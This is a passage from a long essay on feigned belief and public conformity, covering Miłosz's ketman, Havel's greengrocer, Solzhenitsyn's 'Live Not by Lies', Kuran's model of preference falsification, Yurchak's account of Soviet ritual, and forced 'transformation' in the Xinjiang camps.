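Religious believers practice metaphysical ketman. Some hide their faith and support the authorities, hoping that communism will be a purgatory from which people emerge spiritually renewed. Others are openly Catholic but politically obedient, such as the members of PAX, a pro-government association led by Bolesław Piasecki, a fascist before the war. The authorities tolerated these "progressive Catholics" because they could not yet get rid of religion. The Catholics kept some institutions open, and the government could point to their cooperation as proof that Catholics supported it.

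The last kind, ethical ketman, was common among high officials. The Party taught that whatever served the revolution was good, and it treated informing as a virtue. An official practising ethical ketman accepted this in his work but privately kept the older rule that one helps one's friends. According to Rechlewicz, such a person might be capable of mass murder for the revolution and then try to make up for it by being kind to people he knew. A milder case may have saved Miłosz. When the authorities confiscated his passport in Warsaw in December 1950, Natalia Modzelewska, the foreign minister's wife, helped him get it back. Mikanowski suggests that Miłosz was thinking of her and her husband when he wrote about ethical ketman.

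The seven types are probably too different to share one name. An open Catholic in PAX was not hiding his religion, and an official who signed death warrants and protected his friends was hardly a dissenter. Only the sceptic rejected the whole doctrine. The others accepted much of it, as Miłosz intended, because he thought a person had to take a belief partly seriously before he could practise ketman against it. His practitioners were therefore unlike 'Ammār, who did not believe in the idols at all. They were closer to Lifton's subject Robert Chao, who had set out to put on an act and found some of the criticism fair.

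### The pill and the mask

Miłosz took a second metaphor, for people who stopped doubting, from *Insatiability* (1930), a novel by the Polish avant-garde writer Stanisław Ignacy Witkiewicz. *A Wretched Subjectivity* (Jissov, 2021) summarises the plot. A Chinese communist army is advancing on Poland, and missionaries of a prophet called Murti-Bing arrive ahead of it with a drug that makes people receptive to his religion. Converts are happy, but they lose their individual selves and are ready to accept any tyranny. When the army arrives, composers who used to write dissonant music write marches instead.

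Someone who has swallowed the Murti-Bing pill has no need to pretend. In Kelman's terms, he seems to have internalized the belief, while the practitioner of ketman only complies and hides a contrary opinion. But even in the novel the pill does not work perfectly, because the converts cannot fully shed their old personalities and eventually go mad.

Rechlewicz uses this detail to separate the two conditions. In his view, the pill-taker has usually accepted the doctrine out of fear and ambition, cannot admit this, and persuades himself that the doctrine is true, while the practitioner of ketman knows he is saying things he does not believe. Rechlewicz adds that one person can be in both conditions, half persuaded and pretending to be wholly persuaded. Most of Miłosz's own examples fit this description better than they fit either metaphor alone.

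Ketman had its pleasures. Miłosz compared it to chess and to athletic training, since a person who had to weigh every word and facial expression became quicker and more observant. When he came to the West, he was astonished at how carelessly people talked. Deceiving a superior was satisfying, and having to protect something made it more precious. Miłosz summed this up by calling ketman "self-realization against something".

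The main harm was that people could no longer stop pretending. Miłosz wrote that after years of playing a part, a man "can no longer differentiate his true self from the self he simulates". A character in his novel *The Seizure of Power* has learned at school to write what the teacher expects. Under the new regime, he makes himself believe each statement while he is saying it and starts doubting five minutes later. This would work well for deceiving anyone who was listening for insincerity, but a man who did it every day might well lose track of which state was the pretence. Lifton's subject Hu Wei-han reached a similar point in six months and could not say how much of his thought summary he had believed.

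Ketman also made its practitioner depend on the pressure he was resisting. Miłosz imagined a painter who smuggles a little beauty into his picture of a collective farm. With complete freedom the painter would be lost, because beauty matters so much to him only while he is forbidden to paint it. In the 1951 talk, Miłosz went further and said that a person comes to love his ketman, and then the regime, because he could not practise ketman without it. A short essay in The Hedgehog Review draws out the underlying worry that a person without outside pressure might find he has no inner core. Miłosz answered that people could create their own inner tension, but he called this an act of faith, and he had to leave Poland to attempt it.

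Early Shi'ites who hid their religion had a community, a creed and a leader to return to, whereas Miłosz's intellectuals usually had only a private opinion, formed in reaction to the doctrine they recited. They could therefore probably lose it much more easily.

### Tadeusz Kroński

Tadeusz Kroński, a philosopher Miłosz had known in occupied Warsaw, did the most to shape Miłosz's thinking about ketman. Kroński was half Jewish and his wife Irena was Jewish. They survived the German occupation outside the ghetto by rolling cigarettes for the black market, and they hated everything about prewar Poland, where both had met antisemitism at university. After the war they lived in Paris and wrote to Miłosz in America. Kroński wrote that he was optimistic about Eastern Europe as long as Stalinist communism took hold there. In 1948 he imagined teaching Poles to think rationally with the aid of "Soviet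 rifle butts".

Kroński returned to Poland around the time Miłosz defected and taught at the Party's school in Warsaw and at the university. He published an attack on the phenomenologist Roman Ingarden, whom the authorities had already barred from teaching, and called Ingarden's book an example of the decay of bourgeois philosophy. In 1952 he attacked his former teacher Władysław Tatarkiewicz, who had recently lost his university chair to Kroński. He applied to join the Party more than once, but it rejected him each time.

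Miłosz thought that much of this was an act. He told the American monk Thomas Merton that Kroński was "a master of Ketman" who posed as a Marxist but was really a Hegelian and believed in the immortality of the soul. In the poem "Warsaw Faust" (1952), he accused his friend of describing fear as order and might. After Kroński died of a heart attack in 1958, Miłosz portrayed him in the memoir *Native Realm* under the nickname "Tiger", as a brilliant man who disguised himself like an insect that resembles bark. Kroński's friends complained that Miłosz had turned an ordinary cat into a tiger.

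People who knew Kroński in Warsaw disagreed about him. Andrzej Walicki, then a student and later a historian of ideas, saw a man who lived in constant fear and had internalized the terror. Kroński told him privately that Ingarden was a "real philosopher", and also that spies had followed them to their meeting. Jan Garewicz thought Kroński was playing the fool so that people would treat him as a licensed madman. Garewicz had heard about a lecture in 1953 or 1954 on Edward Dembowski, whom the authorities had declared the greatest Polish philosopher of his period. The students understood perfectly when Kroński spent nearly the whole session on a fantastic speech about a brand of cigarette filter, then looked at his watch and regretted that he had time for only a few words on Dembowski's greatness.

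The Hungarian philosopher Ágnes Heller also told a story about a 1956 conference in East Berlin. When news came of Khrushchev's speech against Stalin, the Polish delegates began drafting a reply that criticised Khrushchev for ignoring historical necessity. Kroński objected that Stalinism itself was undialectical and antisemitic.

The Paris letters are the best evidence that Kroński had once meant what he said. Miłosz expected censors to read mail to Poland and wrote more freely to friends in France, and neither man needed to impress the Party in private letters. But Kroński loved to provoke, and Mikanowski thinks it is a mistake to take his remark about rifle butts literally. Miłosz also chose which letters to publish, and one critic has accused him of choosing them to damage Kroński's reputation. The stories from the 1950s suggest that Kroński had stopped admiring Stalinism, if he ever had,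 but still believed that history was moving in a definite direction. He was most likely pretending to be an orthodox Marxist but sincere about Hegel, and he was certainly frightened. The cigarette lecture did no harm, but the reviews helped to justify the treatment of two men who could not answer in print, and Kroński's private respect for Ingarden did not lessen that harm.

### Fear, opportunism and the "Hegelian sting"

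Western reviewers mostly admired *The Captive Mind*. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote a foreword, was struck by its picture of people playing parts that eventually become second nature. Critics grouped the book with Koestler's novel about the Moscow trials. French communists called it American propaganda. It sold only 2,600 copies in its first eighteen months.

Polish émigrés were much more hostile, partly because Miłosz had worked for the government for more than five years and had said on arriving that he admired some of its reforms. Many dismissed ketman as a grand name for cowardice and opportunism, and as an excuse for his own service. The novelist Sergiusz Piasecki, who also had a personal grudge, wrote the harshest attack, but even he thought the chapter on ketman described an "actor's game" that people in Poland really played.

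The most serious critic was Gustaw Herling-Grudziński, a writer who had survived a Soviet labour camp. In 1976 he accused Miłosz of thinking the book up from behind a desk and of self-serving dishonesty, above all about ketman. The poet Zbigniew Herbert, who had lived in Poland under Stalinism, took a similar view. Both believed that Stalinism in Poland had won people over with violence and rewards, and that its ideas had little power of their own.

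Miłosz's letters give the critics a good deal of support. He regarded the novelist Tadeusz Breza as a model of the writer-opportunist, who stayed on good terms with those in power and kept a comfortable place from which to observe events. The poet Jarosław Iwaszkiewicz, whom Miłosz had worshipped in his youth, coexisted easily with the government, received a seat in parliament, and denounced Miłosz after the defection. Miłosz sometimes behaved similarly. At a public reading in Warsaw in January 1951, shortly before he left Poland for good, he recited his translation of an American poem in which the slave-driver Simon Legree goes to hell. The young audience applauded it as an attack on America, as he had calculated they would. He also had little recent experience of daily life in Poland, because he had spent most of the postwar years abroad and learned about the literary scene mainly by post.

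Miłosz did not simply invent ketman. Between 1947 and 1951 the economic historian Witold Kula, who lived in Poland and did not know Miłosz, wrote a story as letters between two educated Romans at the end of the Western Empire. They must decide whether to keep away from the new Christian order or serve it to save something of classical learning, and one finally takes a post translating scripture. Kula could not publish the story until 1958, so he had not written it to excuse himself in public. When copies of *The Captive Mind* reached Poland illegally, many readers there recognised ketman as something they saw around them.

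Miłosz replied to Herling-Grudziński that he had written the book in "live blood" and that its real subject was the "Hegelian sting", the attraction of the idea that history has a necessary course. His favourite example was the Russian critic Vissarion Belinsky, a radical opponent of the tsarist state. Belinsky read Hegel's statement that the real is rational as a command to accept whatever existed, felt liberated, and supported the tsar for almost two years before he argued himself out of it. Miłosz also described a student at Berkeley who read Dostoevsky in his course, changed subjects, and was soon handing out leaflets for the American Communist Party, although no one had threatened him or offered him rewards.

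The example of the Berkeley student shows that Marxism could attract people without fear or reward, but not what moved writers in Warsaw, where both were present. In Poland the sense of historical necessity was also hard to separate from fear, because Soviet power was the main evidence that history was on the Soviet side. The reply also defends the book better than it defends ketman. The Hegelian sting, like Murti-Bing's pill, explains why people came to believe, whereas Herling-Grudziński was objecting to the claim that people who obeyed had been protecting something worthwhile.

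Walicki defended that claim more directly in Partisan Review (1999), where he described ketman as disguised but active resistance and rejected the view that it was a self-justifying mechanism of surrender. He conceded that Miłosz had not believed anyone could outwit the system. Walicki had a personal stake in the question, since he said he had practised ketman in his youth by helping to build the new world in order to save part of the old one. He thought Miłosz had practised a similar kind, submitting to communist rule as a necessary but passing stage, and had broken with the government when it demanded more.

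The charge that ketman could serve as an excuse is harder to answer, because anyone can claim afterwards to have had secret reservations. Muhammad could ask 'Ammār about his heart and trust the reply, but Miłosz gave his readers no way to tell a man who had held a conviction all along from one who adopted it later. His own defection is some evidence in his favour, though a diplomatic passport and friends in Paris made leaving easier for him. People who could not leave needed other evidence, such as a laboratory's results or a friend they had protected.

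By the 1970s Polish readers found ketman a less useful idea, because fewer people believed in the doctrine strongly enough to need a private version of it. Dissidents turned instead to Václav Havel, who asked people to stop pretending altogether.

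## Living in truth as a critique of outward conformity

In the 1970s the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn and the Czech playwright Václav Havel argued that a conformer's public conduct helped to keep everyone else conforming, whatever he protected in private. Their argument also applied to Miłosz's intellectuals, who could tell themselves that ketman protected something. Both writers asked people to stop taking part in public lies and so, in Havel's phrase, to live in truth.

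### Solzhenitsyn's refusals

Soviet police arrested Solzhenitsyn on 12 February 1974, shortly after the first part of *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet camps, appeared in Paris. The government expelled him the next day. On the day of his arrest he released *Live Not by Lies* (Solzhenitsyn, 1974), an essay that told Soviet citizens what they could do in his absence.

He assumed few of them believed the official doctrine. He pictured them grumbling in the smoking rooms of research institutes, then saying they could change nothing. He had already told the country's leaders much the same in a letter. According to A Chronicle of Current Events (2024), the English edition of an underground Moscow bulletin, he wrote that everything rested on "material calculations and the obedience of its subjects", and that compulsory lying had become the most tormenting part of people's lives.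 In the essay, he explains why the authorities still insisted on the lies. Rulers cannot use violence on everybody every day, so they settle for daily participation in lies as proof of submission.

Solzhenitsyn asked people only to refuse to say what they did not think, because he knew they were too frightened to say in public what they did think. In the older vocabulary, he allowed dissimulation (hiding one's beliefs) and forbade simulation (professing false ones), much as the US Defense Department later did for prisoners of war.

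He listed nine things an honest person will not do. Such a person will not write, sign or publish a line that he thinks distorts the truth, or speak one, even as a teacher or an actor. He will not put a false thought into a picture, a piece of music or a technical work, or cite a "guiding" quotation to help his career unless he fully agrees with it. He will not go to a rally against his will, carry a slogan he doubts, or vote for a proposal or candidate he does not support. He will stay away from meetings with a rigged discussion, walk out of any meeting, lecture, play or film as soon as he hears a lie, and refuse to buy newspapers that hide the facts.

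Walking out of a hall at the first false sentence is much harder than keeping quiet, because it shows everyone there what a man thinks. Solzhenitsyn admitted that some people would lose their jobs for a time and that students would suffer, since their tests were "stuffed with lies". He also denied that anyone could escape the choice by taking a technical job, the kind of refuge Miłosz's scientists had relied on. He still called refusing to lie the easiest path available, and promised, without explaining the figure, that once thousands took it the authorities would be unable to touch them.

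Solzhenitsyn's advice not to say false things also depends on the sort of government people face. Robert Chao, one of Lifton's subjects, complained that the Chinese Communists allowed no freedom of silence. A student at a revolutionary university who declined to say false things would have been the subject of the next evening's discussion. Solzhenitsyn, however, was writing for a country whose rulers, he thought, had largely stopped trying to convert anyone.

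### The greengrocer's sign

Havel was one of the first three spokesmen for Charter 77, a January 1977 declaration that called on the Czechoslovak government to respect human rights it had promised to uphold. In *The Power of the Powerless*, an essay written quickly for a planned volume by Polish and Czechoslovak authors, Havel (1978) asked why people kept up a show of loyalty that nobody took seriously.

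Havel's example is the manager of a fruit and vegetable shop who puts a sign in his window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" Head office sent it with the onions and carrots. He has never thought about how the workers might unite, and he puts it up because everyone does and because refusing could cause trouble. Havel argues that the sign nevertheless carries a real message to the man's superiors and to possible informers: "I am obedient and therefore I have the right to be left in peace."

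Havel's greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign that read "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", although it would be true. The official slogan lets him ask what could be wrong with the workers of the world uniting. Havel thought the main use of ideology in a state like his was to give everyone a respectable excuse, from a shopkeeper worried about his job to a minister who wanted to stay in power.

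The authorities had other proof of the man's obedience, since he had voted correctly at union meetings and signed the "anti-Charter", the government's counter-declaration against Charter 77. His customers looked for tomatoes and did not read the sign, but people were well aware of the "panorama" formed by the same slogans in other windows, on lampposts and on notice boards. It reminded them where they lived, what everyone else was doing and what they had to do to avoid trouble. The government therefore needed him to display the sign, whether or not he believed it.

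Havel then imagines that the greengrocer takes down the signs, stops voting in elections he considers a farce and says what he thinks at meetings. His superiors move him to the warehouse and cut his pay. He can no longer hope for a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may lose access to higher education. Most of the people who punish him do so without conviction, for the same reasons he once put up the signs.

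Havel's moral claim is that a person can privately reject the slogan and still, by displaying it, help compel others to do the same. "They need not accept the lie," he writes of conformers, because accepting life within it is enough to make them part of the system. He argues that hidden convictions do nothing to reduce the pressure on the neighbours, not that they are fake. The charge resembles Thomas Mann's against writers who published in Nazi Germany, but Havel extends it to people with no reputation to lend the regime.

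Havel's greengrocer is an awkward example of feigned compliance. Feigning requires a conviction that contradicts the act, and he has no opinion about the slogan he displays. Havel does credit him with a "suppressed identity" that was there all along, but only after he rebels.

Havel also overstated how much a single refusal threatens the system. He wrote that living within the lie can sustain the system only if everyone does it, so anyone who steps out of line threatens it entirely. By 1989 nearly two thousand people had openly defied the system by signing Charter 77, yet it lasted almost thirteen years after the first of them signed.

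### One changed threshold

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) sought to explain when a refusal spreads and why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. The following spring his chief opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately expected him to stay in power. Kuran attributed such surprises to preference falsification. People who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, and hiding it keeps the opposition looking weak.

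In his model, a person has a private preference *x* between 0 (the government's position) and 1 (the opposition's). He chooses a public position *y* to get the most from

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is what he gains from his reputation, which improves as more people publicly share his position. N is what he gains from his integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. Kuran left out the benefit of living under a better government, because one ordinary person's stand has almost no effect on who rules.

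Let S be the share of people who openly oppose the government. Siding with the government gives a person f(1 − S) + N(1 − x), and siding with the opposition gives him F(S) + N(x), where f and F are the rewards of belonging to each camp. As S rises, the reward for conforming falls and the reward for dissenting grows. His threshold is the value of S at which the two totals are equal, and it is lower the more he dislikes the government. Granovetter (1978) had already applied thresholds to riots, which become safer to join as they grow because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

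Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), an article on the East European revolutions of 1989, illustrates the theory with a society of ten people. Each person has a threshold, the percentage of the society that must be in open opposition before he will join.

| Society | Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Open dissent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| A, after the second person's threshold falls to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
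| B | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| B, after the same change | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

In society A, which has ten people, the first dissents whatever the others do, so open dissent starts at 10 per cent. Nobody else will join until it reaches 20 per cent, so the other nine conform. Now suppose an official insults the second person, and his threshold drops from 20 to 10. He joins the first, which raises dissent to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person, who raises it to 30, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until the ninth joins and it reaches 90. The tenth stays loyal because his threshold is 100 per cent, which could be met only if he had already joined. Seven of the eight people who changed sides did so without changing their views.

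Society A illustrates Havel's moral claim on a small scale. Before the insult, the second and third people both have thresholds of 20, so either would speak out if the other did. Both have private convictions, but each stays silent because the other does.

Society B differs from A only in the third person's threshold, which is 30 instead of 20. The same insult there produces only two dissenters. Because thresholds are invisible, neither an outsider nor the people in the two societies could tell them apart beforehand. This counts against Solzhenitsyn's confidence that refusals would multiply, since in B the second person is punished and nothing else changes. The invisibility of thresholds is also a weakness of Kuran's theory, which can explain a sudden revolution after the event by supposing that the thresholds happened to be close together.

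Czechoslovakia in 1989 fits the theory reasonably well. Police beat student marchers in Prague on 17 November, hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating within ten days, and parliament elected Havel president on 29 December. But by then it was clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the government, and communists in Poland had already lost their monopoly of power. Both changes made dissent safer for everyone at once, so it is hard to know how much the few earlier refusals contributed.

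Kuran also expected people to misrepresent their pasts. Once the opposition has won, former supporters of the old government have reason to say they were secretly against it, as some German writers did after 1945. Testimony given after a revolution will therefore make hidden dissent seem more common than it was.

### The price of heroism

Two months after Havel finished his essay, his friend Ludvík Vaculík questioned how much anyone could ask of ordinary people. Vaculík was himself a dissident who had written a famous reform manifesto in 1968, signed Charter 77 and run an underground press. In *On bravery*, he wondered whether he was mature enough to go to prison, which frightened him. He thought every adult should either avoid doing anything that would give them reason to fear prison or consider what was worth the risk. He defended people who did nothing heroic but worked honestly, could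 not be bribed and showed goodwill, because he thought such small deeds counteracted the corrosion of society.

Havel (1979), in *Milý pane Ludvíku* ("Dear Mr Ludvík"), a letter dated 25 January, called Vaculík's piece untrue, insincere and close to defeatist. Havel wrote that a man planning to rob a supermarket can weigh the risk against the loot, but that the authorities also imprisoned people for novels. They had jailed Jiří Gruša for *The Questionnaire* and left Vaculík free after *The Guinea Pigs*, but could just as well have done the reverse, so neither novelist could have predicted which of them would go to prison. Havel added that nobody knows in advance how much they can bear, and that none of the Charter's supporters had decided to become a dissident or go to jail.

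This is a good answer for the novelists, but it does not help the greengrocer. Havel had listed the penalties the greengrocer would face, from a transfer to the warehouse to trouble over his children's schooling. The list is convincing because the penalties were predictable. A shopkeeper could weigh them quite accurately, and many presumably did.

Havel had already given a better reply to the praise of honest work in *The Power of the Powerless*. In 1974 he worked in a brewery under a man he calls Š., who loved his trade and kept proposing improvements. The managers knew less about beer but had better political connections. When Š. wrote to their superiors about the brewery's problems, the authorities labelled him a political saboteur and moved him to an unskilled job elsewhere. He had never meant to oppose the government. Havel concluded that people usually discover they are dissidents long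 after they have become so, and that "thousands of nameless people" were trying to live truthfully without being called dissidents.

Havel was punished for his own position. After he had spent several months under something close to house arrest, the police arrested him and other Chartists in May 1979, and he spent almost four years in prison. Vaculík included Havel's letter in an underground anthology he was editing that year.

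Havel went to prison, but he knew that his fame gave him some protection that Š. did not have. *The Greengrocer's Kin* (Williams, 2018) describes the seemingly powerless man who shares responsibility for an unjust system as a recurring figure in Havel's writings. One such man is the brewery foreman in his play *Audience* (1975), who has to report to the secret police on Vaněk, a banned writer rolling barrels in his cellar. The foreman cannot think what to put in the reports and asks Vaněk to write them himself, but Vaněk refuses on principle. Vaněk has no reply when the foreman, by now very drunk, tells him that intellectuals can have principles because people take an interest in them, while nobody will ever care what becomes of a foreman.

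A parent may object that he would accept a warehouse job as the punishment for refusing to conform, but his children have not agreed to give up university. Solzhenitsyn treated the family mostly as an excuse. He wrote that a man who lies to provide for his children brings them up "in the spirit of lies", and remarked that a refuser's family would at least have black bread and water. He was right that children learn from what their parents do, but he weighed this lesson only against material comfort, and officials usually threatened the child's future. Havel included the threat to the greengrocer's children among the consequences of refusing, but didn't say whether a father may accept it for them. The argument that conformity harms others therefore also applies to refusing, because the greengrocer adds a little to the pressure on thousands of strangers if he keeps the sign up, but seriously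 harms two or three people who depend on him if he takes it down.

The Polish historian Adam Michnik, who had already been imprisoned for his opposition, objected to the contempt that could accompany such demands. His essay "Maggots and Angels" (1979) answered Piotr Wierzbicki's scathing attack on intellectuals who accommodated themselves to the government. Michnik agreed that accommodation could be shameful, but he argued that in the nineteenth century, when Russia, Prussia and Austria ruled Poland, Polish culture had needed people who worked within the law as well as rebels. He feared the "angel" who demands heroism of others as well as of himself and despises anyone with a different idea of duty. He thought such a person was already on the way to a new intolerance.

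This counts more against Solzhenitsyn than against Havel. Solzhenitsyn thought that anyone who lacked the courage to refuse should say to himself, "I am cattle, I am a coward." Havel saw the greengrocer as both a victim of the system and one of its supports, and believed that the line between rulers and ruled ran through every person, presumably including himself.

### Yurchak and the raised hand

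The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, disputed that conformers had been lying at all. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006), he drew on interviews, diaries and letters of people who came of age between the 1950s and the 1980s. He argued that after Stalin's death nobody had the authority to say what official language ought to mean, so officials copied the existing formulas more and more exactly. Repeating the formulas correctly became important, and their literal meaning mostly stopped mattering.

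Yurchak drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between utterances that describe the world and utterances that do something, as a promise does. At a meeting of the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, members voted for resolutions unanimously. One member remembered reading a book throughout and automatically raising a hand at the question "Who is in favour?" In Yurchak's view, raising a hand confirmed the person as a normal member of the group and let everyone get on with things they cared about, which for some Komsomol organisers included rock music. It did not report an opinion, truly or falsely. Many of these people sincerely valued parts of socialism, such as education and concern for others. They tended to find both dissidents and zealous activists odd, because both groups took the official language literally. Yurchak explicitly rejected accounts like Havel's and Kuran's,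 in which a true self hides behind a public mask.

Yurchak's evidence fits Havel's greengrocer, who never thinks about his slogan, better than Havel's own account of a suppressed identity does. It also contradicts Solzhenitsyn's statement that compulsory lying was the worst torment of Soviet life. Yurchak and Solzhenitsyn may each be right about different people. Solzhenitsyn was born in 1918 and had been in the camps, while most of Yurchak's subjects had known the rituals only in their late form, emptied of meaning.

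Kuran's theory could survive the objection with a change. He told the interviewer Mounk that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing it and suffer for it. If Yurchak is right, many of them hardly suffered, and N, the term for that suffering, drops out of the equation. Kuran noted that an earlier theory, by the economist Gordon Tullock, had no such term, and that people in it change sides as soon as they benefit from doing so. A government could therefore collapse just as fast whether its supporters feel nothing or seethe when they raise their hands, so the speed of the collapse does not show which they felt.

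Havel had partly anticipated Yurchak's point. He wrote that nobody reads the slogans and that people need not believe them, so his argument did not depend on the greengrocer's having lied in the ordinary sense. He also had some reason to think that the words still mattered, since the man would have balked at a sign that described his fear. Treating the raised hand as an act rather than a statement may clear the Komsomol member of dishonesty, but a unanimous vote to expel a colleague could end that person's career, even if half the room had been reading instead of listening.

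## Performed loyalty in the Xinjiang camps

In Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, the Communist Party returned in the 2010s to the older aim of changing what people thought. Czechoslovak officials in Havel's time, by contrast, had cared little whether a greengrocer believed the sign in his window. From the spring of 2017, officials in Xinjiang locked up very large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other mainly Muslim peoples in guarded compounds. Inmates had to renounce "extremism", study Chinese and thank the Party. Some former inmates say they pretended to be converted in order to get out.

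The Uyghurs speak a Turkic language and made up three-quarters of Xinjiang's population in 1953. After decades of Han Chinese migration, they now make up about 45 per cent. Riots in the regional capital, Ürümchi, killed 197 people, mostly Han, in July 2009, and attackers killed dozens more in Beijing, Kunming and Ürümchi in 2013 and 2014. The government responded with a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism. After Chen Quanguo became the region's Party secretary in August 2016, the campaign extended to large numbers of people with no known link to violence.

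### How many people the camps held

China has never published the number of people held in the Xinjiang camps. When a UN committee asked for it in 2018, the government replied that it could not state the number because people were "continuously coming and going". In written testimony to the US Congress, the German researcher Adrian Zenz (2023) put the number at "perhaps 1-2 million".

The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), explains how researchers arrive at such estimates. They start from local documents that seem to record which residents were detained. In the places covered, about 10 to 20 per cent of adults from the minority peoples were in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018. Researchers then apply such rates more widely and check the results against building tenders and satellite images of new walls and watchtowers.

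The most detailed local evidence is a set of leaked police spreadsheets from 2018. They cover about 286,000 people, nearly the whole population of Konasheher county, near Kashgar, and list a little over 12 per cent of its minority adults as detained. Applying that rate to all of Xinjiang could give too high a total, because Konasheher is in the mostly Uyghur south, where the campaign was probably harshest, and because the spreadsheets also count people in ordinary prisons. But a list made at one moment leaves out everyone who had already left or had yet to arrive.

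In 2020 the government announced that it had given vocational training to an average of 1.29 million workers a year from 2014 to 2019. According to the South China Morning Post's *China defends its ‘vocational training centres’ in Xinjiang white paper*, two observers thought this figure might indirectly confirm the scale of the camps. Zenz, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Xinjiang*, thought it unlikely that many of these workers had trained in the camps. His caution deserves some weight because he had good reason to welcome official support for his own estimate.

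OHCHR declined to confirm any total number of detainees, but concluded that the centres had held "a substantial proportion" of the Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim minorities between 2017 and 2019. Its staff interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the facilities, and reviewed laws, court statistics and leaked documents. They found large-scale arbitrary detention and credible accounts of torture, and thought the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

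### China's account of the centres

In early 2018 Chinese diplomats denied that the camps existed. That October, about eighteen months after the mass detentions began, the regional government amended its laws to authorise "vocational education and training centres". In an August 2019 white paper, the central government said the centres were for people whom extremists had incited or coerced, or who had committed minor offences. It said trainees learned Chinese, law and job skills, and went through "deradicalization". *Xinjiang training centers a success in fight against terrorism* (Cui, 2019) reported the official claim that the vast majority of trainees had freed their minds from extremism's control. In December 2019 the regional chairman announced that all the trainees had "graduated".

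The government also said that trainees could leave at any time, but none of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been able to leave or even visit home. The amended regional law makes the claim hard to accept too, because it allowed prosecutors to spare an offender from punishment if he would "sincerely repent and voluntarily accept education". A person facing prison as the alternative therefore had to show that he was repentant and wanted to go to the camp.

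### The campaign against Falun Gong

The phrase Xinjiang officials used, "transformation through education" (*jiaoyu zhuanhua*), came from the earlier campaign against Falun Gong, a spiritual and meditation practice that had tens of millions of followers in China by the late 1990s. Jiang Zemin, then the Party leader, saw it as a threat to the Party and banned it in 1999. In *The Learning Curve*, published in China Brief, Sarah Cook of the American organisation Freedom House describes how a new security agency, the 610 Office, set out to make followers give up the practice.

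Police sent followers to labour camps, prisons and "legal education centres", where staff made them watch propaganda films, sing patriotic songs and repent. Guards tortured many who refused. A follower usually had to sign a promise to stop practising, a statement of repentance and a declaration that he had broken with the group. According to Cook, converts often also had to help break down followers who were still refusing.

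Officials had targets, such as Hefei's 2010 plan to transform 70 per cent of its known practitioners within three years. A woman held in Henan province in the 2000s said the warden told her the camp received 10,000 yuan for each person it transformed. Officials working under such schemes had little reason to look closely at a signed statement. The Japanese prosecutors who accepted doubtful recantations in the 1930s were in much the same position.

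Hundreds of thousands of Falun Gong followers have since published statements online withdrawing renunciations they made during "transformation". Truthfulness is one of Falun Gong's three central virtues, so a practitioner who signed a false renunciation to protect his faith also violated its teachings. Muslim detainees in Xinjiang may have taken some comfort from Islamic law, which allows believers to conceal their faith under threat, although Gulbahar Haitiwaji, whose account is the fullest considered here, does not mention this.

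The retractions are good evidence that a great many renunciations did not last, but weaker evidence that the signers had been pretending all along. Most appeared on the movement's own website, and a follower who lost his faith in the camp and recovered it at home would write much the same statement as one who had never wavered.

### How the method reached Xinjiang

Officials in Xinjiang rarely used the term "transformation through education" in connection with Islam before 2014. *Thoroughly Reforming Them Towards a Healthy Heart Attitude* (Zenz, 2018) traces its spread in local government reports. In 2014, Ghulja County sorted 5,000 people into four groups by how stubborn they seemed, then gave the most stubborn group twenty days of training and the least stubborn four days. In 2015, another county held a fifteen-day class for 42 people it considered especially recalcitrant. According to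 the official account, the whole class stood up, burst into tears and announced that they must "repent" and "become new persons".

Counties reported success rates of 70 to 92 per cent. A course of a few days could hardly have changed so many people's beliefs, but local officials had an interest in reporting that it had. Some of them seem to have expected little more than conformity from most villagers. In late 2015 a senior Party official in the region's justice department said that 70 per cent of people in a typical village merely "change with the wider surroundings", and that the other 30 per cent were "polluted" by extremism and needed concentrated education.

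Cook argues that experience with Falun Gong also came to Xinjiang through particular officials. Chen Quanguo had been a senior Party official in two provinces while they ran "transformation" campaigns. Fu Zhenghua, who headed the 610 Office in 2015 and 2016, later became minister of justice, and his ministry seems to have managed much of the Xinjiang programme. She concedes that Chen's personal role in the earlier campaign is hard to establish. The shared vocabulary, quotas and classes are stronger evidence of a link than the officials' careers.

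The two campaigns also overlapped in the camps. Xinjiang Victims Database's *Two years of being illegally locked up in Xinjiang “education-and-training centers”* (2025) is a translated account attributed to a Falun Gong practitioner from Ürümchi. The writer is anonymous, but the account's details about one named victim match internal police records.

### What detainees had to do

Many detainees did not know what they had done wrong. The Karakax List, a leaked spreadsheet on 311 people from one county, gives reasons such as wearing a veil or a beard, having too many children, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country. Former detainees told OHCHR that officials had sent them to the centres for downloading WhatsApp or having contacts abroad. Others heard only that there was a quota to fill.

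Detainees still had to confess. Several described group hearings without lawyers, often after months in detention, at which they had to choose their offences from a list of 72 or 75 "crimes". "I was asked to confess a crime", one man said, but he did not know which. Unlike the airmen in Korea, who had to invent their crimes, these detainees could pick one from the list, which made confession easier and probably less meaningful to them. The list also made ordinary religious life something to repent of.

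Between confessions, detainees followed a daily routine of memorising Party texts and singing what they called "red songs". One remembered singing until the veins stood out on people's faces. In Amnesty International's *‘Political education’*, a former detainee recalls having to sing that Xi Jinping was "the father of China, father of the world". Zenz cites eyewitnesses who had to criticise their religious traditions, confess their faults and denounce other inmates. Those who disobeyed were denied food or sleep, or faced beatings and solitary confinement. Detainees also had to write reflections for their classes, similar to, but shorter than, the thought summaries of the 1950s.

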